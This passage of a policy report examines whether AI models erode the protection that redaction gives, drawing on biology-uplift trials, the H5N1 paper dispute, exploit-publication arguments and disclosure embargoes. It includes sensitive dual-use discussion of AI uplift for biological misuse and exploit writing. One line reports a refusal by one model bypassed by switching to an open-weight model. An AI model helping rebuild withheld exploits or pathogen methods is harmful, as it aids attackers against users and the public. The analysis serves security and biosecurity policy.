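| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | Success rates |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Success rates |

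The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If half the people without AI can write a workable plan, multiplying their odds by 4.7 raises the share to 82%, only 1.6 times as many people. If 10% can do it without AI, the share rises to 34%. Transformer reported AISI's result as making success "almost five times more likely", which would be about right only if very few controls had succeeded. Similarly, AI users in Active Site's trial were 1.25 times as likely as controls to succeed at growing cells, but their odds were 1.8 times as high.

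Much of the difference remains after allowing for this. Accuracy more than tripled in the computer-based study, while even the top of the interval for a typical laboratory task is 2.62. A likely reason is that the model's text is often the finished answer in a computer-based task, so a person can copy it without understanding it. In a laboratory, someone has to turn the text into actions and may not discover a mistake until days later. The failure could then have several causes, including the advice, the materials and the person's technique.

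Professional scientists report a similar contrast. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. But it describes a system, CRISPR-GPT, that helped junior researchers complete gene-editing experiments. These researchers already had some training, so they could presumably follow advice that a beginner could not have used.

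This middle group may matter more than novices for biological misuse, and it is the hardest to study. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that researchers start piloting trials with experts now and repeat laboratory trials about every six months. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. Active Site's participants used models that are now about a year and a half old.

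### Tacit knowledge

Long before chatbots, scholars of weapons programmes disputed that anyone with the right documents could build a biological weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argues that such programmes were slow, expensive and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they invested. Living organisms react to small changes in handling and behave unpredictably. The scarce resource was specialised knowledge, and a programme's organisation and management determined whether it could use that knowledge.

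Much of this knowledge is tacit, learned through practice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, describe three kinds that researchers distinguish:

- Weak tacit knowledge could be put into words, but often nobody has done so.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is physical, like the muscle memory needed for delicate work.
- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members coordinate what they know.

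In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera emphasises the physical kind and argues that people learn it from a mentor at the bench rather than by reading. If that is right, a model trained on text can't pass it on.

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think people take too much reassurance from this barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole procedure reliably in weeks to months. Only the rarest skills, such as diagnosing an undocumented failure, take years, and Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022 alone, so many people already have the basics.

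Active Site's trial has evidence for both sides. More than half of the controls grew cells using only the internet, although the researchers had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But in each group, fewer than one in 14 participants completed the core sequence in eight weeks. A novice who can learn each skill in a few weeks may still be unable to learn all of them and get every stage to work.

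Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology had already partly eroded tacit knowledge before language models, and the participants' preference for YouTube fits this view. A video shows how something should look, which is hard to describe in writing, but it doesn't show viewers their own mistakes. A model that watches people work could help with that.

To coach someone well through an experiment, an AI assistant would have to recognise what went wrong and decide what to try next. AISI found that the best models of 2025 were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a benchmark for a related skill, interpreting raw results from 100 routine tasks. It uses raw results because real laboratory data are messier than the figures in published articles.

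Models are much weaker at choosing the next experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, leaving out what the laboratory chose. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint but a novice probably couldn't, so for now a model would be more useful to the biologist, even though the novice needs more help.

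This makes tacit knowledge a weaker barrier than it first appears. People can learn much of the manual part without AI. The part that takes years is mainly judgement, which models could eventually supply because it isn't physical work. Models may also take over some of the manual work by controlling laboratory equipment. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone, though only in simulation and with harmless organisms.

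### What leaving out a laboratory step protects

A missing laboratory step is harder to replace than missing code, mainly because it is harder to check. A coding model can run a program, read the error message and try again within seconds. Someone testing a guess about a laboratory step may wait days for a result and use up materials that are difficult to replace. If the experiment fails, they can't be sure the guess was wrong. AI can easily produce ten plausible guesses, but testing them all could take months.

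The difficulty of laboratory work would still prevent some misuse if the missing step were published, so the omission deserves credit only for the protection it adds. Suppose that 100 novices would try a method if a researcher published it in full, and that two would succeed, but that none would succeed with one step missing. These numbers are invented, but the success rate is no higher than Active Site's trial would suggest. The omission stops only two people, because the difficulty of the work would stop the other 98 anyway.

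Withholding finished exploit code can stop far more than two in 100, because script kiddies could have run the code without understanding it. But AI also removes that protection more easily, because script kiddies can run an exploit that a model rebuilds for them.

Omitting a laboratory step protects mainly against people who could do the rest of the work. They are far fewer than novices but more dangerous, and a model's suggestions are more useful to them because they can tell which ones make sense. Anthropic's trial suggests that AI already improves such people's plans, but none of the laboratory trials described here included them. The protection probably depends on whether the missing information is available elsewhere. If it is standard practice or appears in other papers, a model may supply it in minutes, as it would routine code. If it is a new result that the researcher found only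 after many failed experiments, a model can suggest candidates, but someone still has to test them.

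## The arguments over publishing redacted work

Redacted publication means publishing a result without the details thought to be dangerous. People argued about it long before AI could supply the missing details. The best-known dispute was over two papers on bird flu, and much of it was about who would receive the full text.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011, the H5N1 influenza virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them. That year, two research groups submitted papers on laboratory-modified versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin and Tokyo sent its to *Nature*.

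The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee, what the journals should do. The board had no legal power to change the papers, according to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Board members called this "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences" in a statement included in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

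The case for redaction rested on four claims:

- The details could help someone cause a pandemic.
- That person could not easily get them elsewhere.
- The general conclusions would provide most of the public benefit, because governments would know to prepare.
- Scientists and health officials who needed the details could still get them privately.

The claim about private access failed first. The editors of both journals reserved judgement until the government explained how genuine researchers would get the missing details, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. A comment in *Nature*, *The Fight over Flu*, asked who would choose the recipients and who would stop them passing the details on. The government had promised a secure system, but nobody managed to build one in time. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people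 who read both the full and redacted versions. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers, because health officials needed the information soon and there was no practical way to limit it to the right people.

Export law made private sharing even harder. Governments normally exempt basic research from controls on weapons-related technology, but only if researchers share it openly. The two groups lost this exemption when they agreed to limit distribution to keep the details from criminals (WRVO, *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo*, 2012). When the board met again in March, its foreign advisers needed special licences to read the new drafts and had to return their paper copies afterwards.

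The WHO group also doubted that redaction would keep the details secret. The methods were not new, so some participants thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. This is a version of premise 2 of this report's main argument, with a specialist in place of the AI. It is a good reason to doubt that redaction stops specialists, but a weaker one to doubt that it stops everyone else. However, a model trained on the same literature could now give less experienced people some of the help a specialist could.

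The WHO group argued that health officials could use the details to recognise dangerous changes in viruses circulating in nature. Some countries where H5N1 circulated had also supplied viruses to the WHO network that provided the researchers' samples. The board's majority later worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding health information from them and cooperate less.

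In March the board reversed its advice. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would, and doubted that existing surveillance was fast enough to make much use of the data.

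The board did not reverse its position solely because it judged the details safe. Michael Imperiale, a board member, told NPR that officials had said the papers couldn't be shared with only some people. The board then had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, which was a different question from the one it had answered in December. Members on both sides of the split vote still wanted a way to give selected people access to sensitive results.

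The full papers appeared in May and June 2012, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*, so nobody learned whether the redacted versions would have kept the details from anyone. The episode is much better evidence about the practical drawbacks of redaction than about how well it protects against misuse.

Secrecy also caused confusion. In the retrospective *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a judge who had served on the board, recalls that hundreds of hours of closed discussion led to leaks, reporting errors and criticism from people who hadn't read the papers. Members couldn't correct any of it without breaking confidentiality. Ehrlich argues that someone should have considered the risk of misuse before the research began, not when the papers were ready to publish.

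From 2012, US federal agencies had to check proposals involving certain dangerous organisms before funding them. Epstein describes a stricter 2013 framework for work that could make H5N1 more transmissible. Among other conditions, researchers had to expect to share their findings broadly. A project whose results would need redacting would have difficulty meeting that condition. Reviewing proposals early avoids having to decide who gets the full text, but these policies covered only government-funded research.

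### The case for publishing exploits

In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee argues that withholding exploits mainly hurts defenders. McKee is director of vulnerability intelligence at Rapid7, a security company that has an interest in this view because it maintains Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits.

McKee starts from the claim that capable attackers will write their own exploit for any valuable flaw, whatever researchers publish. The attack records support this. Langflow came under attack within 20 hours without any public code, and ransomware gangs regularly use unpublished exploits. But withholding code never stopped these attackers, so the claim shows that withholding has limits but doesn't establish how well it deters less capable ones.

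McKee concedes that unskilled attackers can run public code they don't understand, and that this makes attacks more likely. McKee considers this less dangerous than leaving capable attackers with exclusive knowledge of an exploit, but the column gives no figures. Kenna Security's data suggest the added risk is large, since flaws with public code drew about nine-tenths of all attack activity, and their popularity probably doesn't explain all of that. A small company that intelligence agencies wouldn't bother to attack may have more to fear from people reusing public code than from attackers with exclusive knowledge.

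McKee's opening example also supports this. McKee describes attackers using a public proof of concept for React2Shell, a flaw in the React web toolkit, to target more than 50 organisations within hours. The flaw became public on 3 December 2025. According to Baines, in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, the first supposed exploits were almost entirely useless AI-generated code. Somebody posted one that worked on the afternoon of 4 December, and usable exploits then multiplied. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck, where Baines works, had approved 128 exploits and rejected 127. According to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), the flaw's discoverer published a proof of concept on 5 December, a day after the first working one.

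This sequence comes close to the comparison that the exploit-writing experiments lacked, because people had the same flaw and the same AI tools before and after working code appeared. For about a day, most people who posted AI-written code failed to produce a usable exploit. After one good example appeared, over a hundred usable versions followed, so public code evidently still mattered to this group. The comparison is imperfect, though, because anyone with a working private exploit had little reason to post it, and state-backed groups were attacking within hours. People also had more time to work on the problem after 4 December, and the models were a year older than today's. The discoverer's decision to withhold code delayed public working code by about a day, much as Horizon3's had with the Erlang flaw, because somebody else published first.

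McKee next argues that defenders need working code to check whether their alarms detect an attack and their protections stop it. Many security teams do, but that doesn't mean everyone does. A company that only wants to know whether its servers are vulnerable can use a test that reports the flaw without taking control of them. A security firm that receives the code privately can write detection rules for all its customers.

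JKU gives another reason to want working code. AI tools can produce far more reports of supposed flaws than maintainers can check, and a proof of concept quickly shows which flaws are real. This is a strong argument for including a proof of concept in every private report, but it gives no reason to publish the code, since maintainers are the ones who have to sort the reports.

It is also unclear whether publication makes defenders act faster, since Mitra and Ransbotham's data and Kenna Security's point in opposite directions.

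McKee also argues that AI now favours openness, because a security firm can give a model a published proof of concept and get detection rules within seconds. The column doesn't report how well such rules work. A rule based on one exploit may miss another that attacks the same flaw differently. Mythos Preview has written an exploit using an approach that human experts had dismissed. Defenders also have to install a rule before the attack arrives for it to help.

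McKee ends the column by asking for a middle ground and warning that reckless disclosure can cause harm, but doesn't say whether researchers should wait for a patch or how long to wait after one. McKee's disagreement with a researcher who publishes an exploit a month after the fix may therefore be smaller than the headline suggests.

### If AI rebuilds the code for both sides

One objection to McKee's point about AI is that if a model can help a defender use a published exploit, a good enough model can write the exploit for the defender. Publishing the exploit then does less harm but also less good, as in Swire's case of information that is already effectively public.

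A little algebra shows what follows. Let H be the harm that publishing would do if nobody could rebuild the code, and B the good it would do. Suppose AI already lets attackers do a share a of that harm without publication, and lets defenders get a share d of the good. Then:

net benefit of publishing = B × (1 − d) − H × (1 − a)

If a and d are equal, the formula becomes (B − H) × (1 − a). AI then makes the decision less important but doesn't change which choice is better, unless both sides can rebuild everything. In that case, the choice makes no difference. The better choice can change only if AI helps one side more than the other. The numbers below are invented, with H = 100 and B = 60.

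| Share that AI supplies without publication | Harm from publishing | Good from publishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None to either side | 100 | 60 | Withhold |
| 80% to both | 20 | 12 | Withhold, but little is at stake |
| 80% to attackers, 20% to defenders | 20 | 48 | Publish |
| 20% to attackers, 80% to defenders | 80 | 12 | Withhold |

A publisher needs to know how well both defenders and attackers can rebuild exploits. The formula treats H as constant, but AI may increase it by helping beginners use published code.

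Unequal access to models can favour either publishing or withholding. A defender whose commercial model refuses to write an exploit may be worse off than a criminal running GLM-5.3, and that favours publishing. In the months when only Anthropic's chosen partners had Mythos Preview, they could rebuild exploits that most attackers could not, and that favoured withholding. But the partners were not typical defenders, and a small company may have nobody who could direct a model. Such a company wouldn't get much from a published exploit either, so it depends on what its security suppliers can rebuild.

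An attacker needs an exploit that works against a real target, while a defender often needs only a crash that confirms the flaw is present. Models learned to produce crashes first. Opus 4.8 used 11 of 18 patches to crash Firefox's script engine but wrote only two exploits. Defenders with such a model could already produce most of what a published crash would give them, while attackers would still gain a great deal from a published exploit. When models are at that level, a researcher might reasonably release the crash and withhold the exploit.

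Attackers may also be able to act sooner than defenders, even when both can rebuild an exploit equally quickly. If both have it after a day, the attacker can use it immediately, but the defender may still be waiting for a maintenance window. Publishing the exploit on the first day doesn't itself shorten that wait, though it might persuade a manager to bring the window forward.

In laboratory biology, the objection mostly doesn't apply yet. A model can suggest what a missing result might be, but neither side can be sure without doing the experiment, so a and d are both fairly low and publication still does much of the harm and good it did before. Defence is also slower. Even if health officials can reconstruct a redacted paragraph about a dangerous change in a virus, they may need years to prepare for it, including time to develop a vaccine.

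### What researchers on offensive AI do

Researchers who build AI agents for attacking computer systems must decide with every paper whether to publish their code in full. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers and found that only four (7%) expressly withheld or restricted code for security reasons. Although 57% of the papers recognised that others could misuse the work, only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure.

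A countermeasure counted as concrete if the researchers restricted the code for security reasons, reported a new flaw or a way around a model's safeguards to the company responsible, or gave advice specifically about defending against AI attackers. General advice, such as keeping systems updated, was counted separately.

| | Released code or prompts (27 papers) | Released neither (27 papers) |
|---|---|---|
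| Recognised possible misuse | 19 (70%) | 12 (44%) |
| Reported a concrete countermeasure | 4 (15%) | 4 (15%) |
| Reported a concrete countermeasure or general advice | 11 (41%) | 7 (26%) |

Researchers who released their work were more likely to discuss its dangers than those who didn't. Happe and Cito found no concrete safeguard other than withholding in the papers that released nothing. All four papers that gave advice on defending against AI attackers had released their code or prompts. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that some researchers treat withholding as a substitute for helping defenders. If an AI model can rebuild the withheld code, those researchers lose their only precaution.

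The share of papers with some countermeasure rises from 15% to 70% if every unexplained omission is treated as a deliberate precaution and general advice is counted too. Happe and Cito present this as the most charitable reading. They also stress that they audited what papers reported, so researchers may have taken precautions they didn't mention.

Nearly all the papers (91%) described safeguards to keep the agent from damaging anything during the experiments. Few covered what would happen after publication as thoroughly, and only two mentioned that better models would make the work easier to abuse. An attacker can connect a published agent to each new model and get a more capable tool, whereas an exploit becomes less useful over time as systems are patched.

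The audit deliberately left out systems that only generate exploits, so it can't show how researchers in that closely related field behave.

### Open code and ethics at the same conference

Security conferences now press researchers to share their code and to consider who might misuse it. In 2026, USENIX Security, one of the leading conferences, required an "Open Science" appendix and an "Ethical Considerations" appendix. In the first, researchers had to list the code, data and other material needed to judge the paper, and they had to make that material available when they submitted the paper. In the second, they had to explain why they had decided to publish. USENIX acknowledged in its guidance that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish at all.

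USENIX allowed authors to withhold material to stop attackers using it "before defenses are deployed", if reviewers agreed. Its instructions said that if reviewers found the explanation unconvincing, the authors had to share the material or the paper would not be published. For sensitive material, USENIX recommended storage sites where authors could approve each reader. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, breaking the sharing rule means immediate rejection, even for a paper that reviewers have conditionally accepted.

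Under these rules, an author who withholds code has to convince reviewers that doing so is justified. Releasing everything automatically satisfies the sharing requirement, though reviewers can still reject a paper for releasing something dangerous. A researcher who wants the paper accepted and is unsure about the risk therefore has a reason to release the code.

The exception's wording also suits ordinary software flaws better than AI agents. For a flaw, defences are deployed when users install the patch. A program that attacks whatever its user chooses has no similar date, so it is hard to say when the exception would end. The 2027 rules replace that wording with "adversarial risk", which sets no time limit.

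USENIX's preliminary 2027 call makes the ethics appendix optional, though strongly encouraged, and keeps the open-science appendix compulsory. The organisers expect most papers to need only limited ethical analysis and want to focus effort on cases with new or serious risks. Even in 2026, none of the six conferences that Happe and Cito compared required every paper to discuss misuse.

Other conferences have similar policies. In 2026, ACM CCS required an ethics appendix only for papers with potential ethical concerns, according to ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers*. The conference says it also adopted an open-science policy that year. AsiaCCS's *Call for Papers* for 2027 lets authors withhold material if they state a valid reason. Under these policies, authors largely decide whether their work raises a concern, and the audit suggests that many who wrote about offensive agents would not have reported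 one.

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that interest in research ethics grew after incidents such as one at the University of Minnesota, where researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel without consent. The objection was to how the researchers treated people during the study, so withholding the paper's code would not have answered it.

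Conference rules also don't cover preprints, which researchers post online without review. Nineteen of the papers in Happe and Cito's audit were preprints, including all four that restricted their code for security reasons. However, researchers also released code or prompts more often with preprints (68%) than with the other papers (40%). With so few papers, the difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that peer review made researchers more careful.

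### What redaction costs

Claims in a redacted paper are harder to check. Suppose a paper reports that an agent broke into 80% of its test systems, but the researchers withhold both the agent and the logs. Readers can't tell whether the agent was good or the systems were easy. A company could announce a dangerous capability, cite safety as the reason for withholding the evidence, and never have the claim properly tested. Google avoided this problem for its quantum circuits with a zero-knowledge proof, but nobody has a comparable proof that an attack program works as well as its makers report.

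The 2027 USENIX rules allow authors to show reviewers the code in confidence and say which parts they won't make public. That lets a few people check the work before publication, but it doesn't help a scientist who doubts the result two years later.

Redaction also blocks replication, which means repeating a study to see whether the result holds. The strongest agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested did worse on papers without code, and missing code plausibly hampers an honest scientist at least as much as a criminal. The scientist also has the harder task, because any working version is enough for a criminal, but the scientist needs to know whether the original worked. If a rebuilt version fails, the original claim may be false or the copy may be bad, and using a better coding model doesn't show which is true. AI could therefore remove most of the protection that redaction provides while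 leaving much of its harm to science.

False reassurance is the hardest harm to measure. Defenders can put off fixing a flaw because no exploit code for it is public. The 2019 formula by Jacobs and colleagues, for example, predicts a much lower chance of attack in that case. That was sensible when few people could write an exploit. If attackers now rebuild withheld exploits privately, defenders may give a flaw low priority while it is already being attacked.

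Publishers can mislead themselves in the same way by assuming that whatever they removed is still hard to supply. They could test this before publication by giving the redacted version to a strong open-weight model and checking whether it restores the missing part. None of the conference rules described here includes such a test. If the model failed, publishers would need to repeat the test with later models, since one released a few months afterwards might succeed.

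## Withholding more than the code, or showing it to fewer people

If a model can restore a missing exploit, a publisher who still wants to slow attackers down can withhold more, or show the material to fewer people. For a software flaw, there are five layers to withhold:

| Layer | What it gives an attacker | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | A working attack | Security teams testing their defences |
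| Proof of concept | A way to trigger the flaw | The same teams, and maintainers checking a report |
| Patch | The flaw's location | Everyone who runs the program |
| Description | An idea of what to look for | Everyone deciding what to update first |
| The bare fact that a flaw exists | A reason to look | Everyone planning an update |

Each layer further down is harder to withhold because more people need it. The exploit-writing tests showed that models can often supply the top two layers. They provide less evidence of what a model can do with a patch that nobody has explained, a vague description or a rumour, but three incidents in 2026 provide some.

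### OCaml, Linux and PHP

The developer whose account Schneier relayed, Anil Madhavapeddy, is a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. The OCaml security team usually keeps a flaw secret for 90 days. In August, Willison (2026) described what happened when OCaml developers shared a fix publicly for discussion. Such discussions normally take a few days, with a release in a week or two. About ten minutes after this one began, Madhavapeddy's website started receiving requests that probed for the flaw.

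When Madhavapeddy tried to find an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, Claude Fable refused, but agents running the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro found one.

The ten minutes measure how soon someone started looking, and there is no sign that anyone broke in. Some of the probes may have been coincidence, since automated scanners constantly test websites for common flaws. Madhavapeddy knows OCaml well and presumably knew the answer already, which makes it much easier to give an agent a useful hint and recognise a correct result. An attacker who had heard only a rumour would have more false leads to check.

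In the Linux case, the patches were public but their significance was secret. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two flaws in the Linux kernel on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to a developers' mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*. On 7 May Kim sent the details and an exploit to a private list for the organisations that distribute Linux, under an embargo until 12 May. Also on 7 May, someone outside the embargo published an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim then published everything, with the distributors' agreement.

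Help Net Security called this a leak. SiCk (2026), who published the exploit, denies in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* having had any contact with people in the embargo. SiCk built the exploit from the public fix after another researcher pointed out that the fix resembled one for a recent serious flaw. James (2026), a Linux developer, replied that the episode "tells us a lot" about how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. It is weaker evidence about AI, because SiCk didn't mention using a model and the first public hint came from a person.

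Kim's full disclosure covered the second flaw, which SiCk's exploit didn't. On 8 May, Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Dirty Frag* that the latest stable kernels fixed the first flaw but that no released version fixed the second.

Word of two critical PHP flaws leaked before the project announced a security release. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the flaws, which could let a stranger run code on a server. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the foundation says the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, without technical details. At 19:30 the project announced that a security release was coming, and it moved the release forward a day, to 14:00 on 21 October.

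At around 20:00, Calif, a security firm that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its proof of concept working against several targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread. The foundation says the video helped speed up other people's proofs of concept, though it doesn't estimate by how much. The patch came out about 18 hours after the video, so their effects are hard to separate. It is also unclear whether the catalogue numbers alone would have been enough, because they had circulated for only about five hours when the video appeared.

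Someone had apparently found at least one of the flaws before the patches were released. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days earlier.

The three cases together show that withholding an exploit achieves little once a fix is public and someone is watching for it. They are weaker evidence that a rumour is enough for an attacker to find the flaw. Madhavapeddy's agents knew roughly what they were looking for, whereas an attacker who hears only that "there is a critical flaw in PHP" has an entire programming language to search.

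### What defenders lose without a description

Some maintainers now say less about their fixes. In an April discussion among open-source maintainers, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Tarreau (2026) described treating flaws found by AI as already public. Tarreau now removes unneeded details from the notes that accompany code changes and releases the fix. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this also hides security fixes from people who build the code into other products, so they miss some.

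Attackers and defenders can both use AI to look for unexplained fixes, but an attacker can miss some and still succeed. Suppose each side's model detects 90% of these fixes. Out of 100 fixes, a company misses ten. If the two models' errors are independent, the attacker finds about nine of those ten. The company would do better if both sides used the same model, because they would tend to miss the same fixes.

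An administrator can install a patch without seeing an exploit, but needs a description of the vulnerability to tell whether the patch is urgent, whether it affects a feature the company uses, and what to switch off in the meantime. InfoQ reported that even with PHP's public instructions, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had installed.

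Hiding the description may therefore make people patch more slowly. In the delay model with τ = 10 days, delaying attackers by one day does no good if hiding the description also raises τ to 11 days. Withholding only the exploit is less likely to slow patching, because few users need the exploit to decide what to install.

A publisher can leave out the cause of a flaw but still state which versions it affects, how serious it is and what users should do. PHP initially withheld even more, telling users to expect a release before explaining what it would fix. That gave attackers a reason to look for the flaw, but it also let administrators arrange staffing in advance.

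Hiding security fixes may soon become harder. In the same discussion, Greg KH (2026) told Perez that from the end of 2027 an EU law will require projects to report their security fixes, which would give distributors a list to follow.

### How long a flaw can stay secret

Some security researchers say the 90-day disclosure window is obsolete. They argue that it made sense when few people could find a given flaw and exploits took a long time to write. If AI has made flaws easy to find, a long embargo mainly gives other finders more time to exploit them. Kuan-Ting Chen, for example, independently reported one of Kim's Linux flaws nine hours after Kim did.

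How much this matters depends on how quickly attackers find the same flaw. In an invented example, if they would take 1,000 days on average, they have a 9% chance of finding it during a 90-day embargo. If AI cuts the average to 60 days, the chance rises to 78%, but shortening the embargo to 14 days would reduce it to 21%. Nobody has good data on the real averages, because attackers don't report what they find.

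A shorter embargo protects users only if it leads to an earlier fix or lets them protect themselves in some other way. Otherwise, every attacker learns of a flaw that perhaps only one had found. In the timeline Willison reproduces, the security company Wiz reported the PHP flaws on 24 August. PHP acknowledged the report on 21 September and released patches on 21 October. A strict 14-day limit would have expired two weeks before the acknowledgement and more than six weeks before the patches. A deadline might have sped up PHP's reply, but probably not by that much.

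On the other hand, the attempt that Amazon recorded came eight weeks into the embargo, and a patch in September might have prevented it, so both sides can reasonably cite the PHP case.

The Linux kernel has gone furthest, with a policy of immediately disclosing reports that appear to come from AI. In May, Coopersmith (2026) listed other maintainers who were facing floods of reports and seemed to agree. Allard (2026) thinks embargoes were always "a very poor idea".

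Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large projects and keeps them private for at most 90 days, gave practical reasons for considering immediate disclosure. His team was handling so many private reports that accidental leaks were becoming more common. Developers were also putting secret details into public AI services to get help with fixes. If the reports were public, more people could help.

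Smaller projects are also receiving many more security reports. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, said the project had received about 20 in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. About three-quarters of the recent reports contained something worth investigating, so the maintainer couldn't ignore them.

Stanley also passed on colleagues' objections. They said AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw with one may just mean that anyone with enough time and money could. They also said new data takes about six months to get into a public model, which is longer than the embargo lasts. Stanley decided to keep embargoes for now but to avoid them when they aren't necessary.

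Holt (2026), who maintains a small free operating system, objected that even if a model can find a flaw in a project, that doesn't mean anyone has used it to look there. Holt added that a hobbyist with a day job can't immediately fix a flaw disclosed at noon, and still has to test a fix that AI writes. Holt wanted at least a few days before publication, though not 90, and suggested that anyone who publishes immediately should include a possible patch.

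Holt and Stanley are mostly describing different projects. Many people scan popular software, so a second person is more likely to find the same flaw, and the project may have staff who can respond. Both are less likely with obscure software. A single deadline for all software will therefore be too long for some projects and too short for others.

Two organisations have kept a period of secrecy but shortened it. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its limit on secrecy from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August. It calls immediate disclosure "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, but says that secrecy also stops volunteers who might fix a flaw from hearing about it. CPANSec (2026), which handles security for Perl's library of shared code, cut its default from 28 days to 14. Some authors objected, and CPANSec stresses that the 14 days are a recommendation and authors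 can ask for more time.

Short limits aren't entirely new. The private list that Kim used already limited secrecy to 14 days in 2023, though its organiser, Solar Designer, acknowledged in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023) that this might be too short for some flaws, especially in processors. According to Openwall, the 44 reports sent to the list between January and July 2025 stayed secret there for about seven days on average. But the total period of secrecy may be longer. Kim, for example, told the kernel's maintainers about a week before telling the list.

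### Private fixes and faster updates

A project can also develop a fix in private and publish it only when users can install it, so that attackers can't study the patch before then. In Firefox, fixes were public for a median of 19 days before release. If attackers could exploit each flaw as soon as its fix was public, and users patched with τ = 10 days after release, keeping fixes private until release would remove about two-thirds of the exposure. Users who update late would also be spared those 19 days, but those days make up less of their total exposure, because attackers can still study the patch after release.

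Willison and a colleague did this in September for Datasette, a tool for publishing data. They spent almost a week in a private repository, where one wrote a test for each flaw and the other wrote the fix. Other volunteers couldn't help or spot mistakes during that time, which is the drawback Stanley described. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that in November PHP had to repair an incomplete fix from its October patches. More reviewers might have caught the error, though we can't conclude from this that secrecy or haste caused it.

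Faster updates help against attackers who already know about the flaw, and they don't require hiding anything. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy proposed shipping fixes continuously and using "virtual patching", in which a network provider blocks attacks before they reach a server. A provider can protect many websites at once this way, but someone has to tell it what to block, and filters can miss variations on an attack.

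Installing updates quickly is also risky, because criminals sometimes take over a developer's account and publish a malicious update. Willison therefore recommends waiting a few days before installing new versions of software components, in case someone else spots a problem. But waiting leaves users open to attacks on the flaws that real updates fix. They could install security fixes immediately and wait for everything else, although a criminal could then label a malicious update as a security fix.

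Updating in a hurry is also hard on people. PHP's volunteers had to work through the night before the early release. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), one developer submitted the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, and governments across Europe took servers offline.

### Giving the code only to defenders

In one form of gated access, CPANSec offers proof-of-concept scripts and suggested patches to the people who wrote the affected code. This is about the easiest case for gating, because the recipients are obvious and need the material to fix the flaw. The private Linux list has more recipients, but they also have a specific job, preparing updates before the flaw becomes public.

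Deciding which security companies should see the code is harder. Microsoft runs an early-warning programme that tells them about flaws so that they can protect their customers. After the attacks on SharePoint in July 2025, some experts suspected that a participant had leaked information. Microsoft then stopped giving proof-of-concept code to firms in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those firms now get a general written description when the patch comes out.

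The restriction may well prevent leaks before a patch exists, when an attacker has nothing else to work from. It is less useful once the patch is out, because anyone can then give the patch and the description to a model. Customers of the excluded firms may also get protection later than others, although they had nothing to do with any leak.

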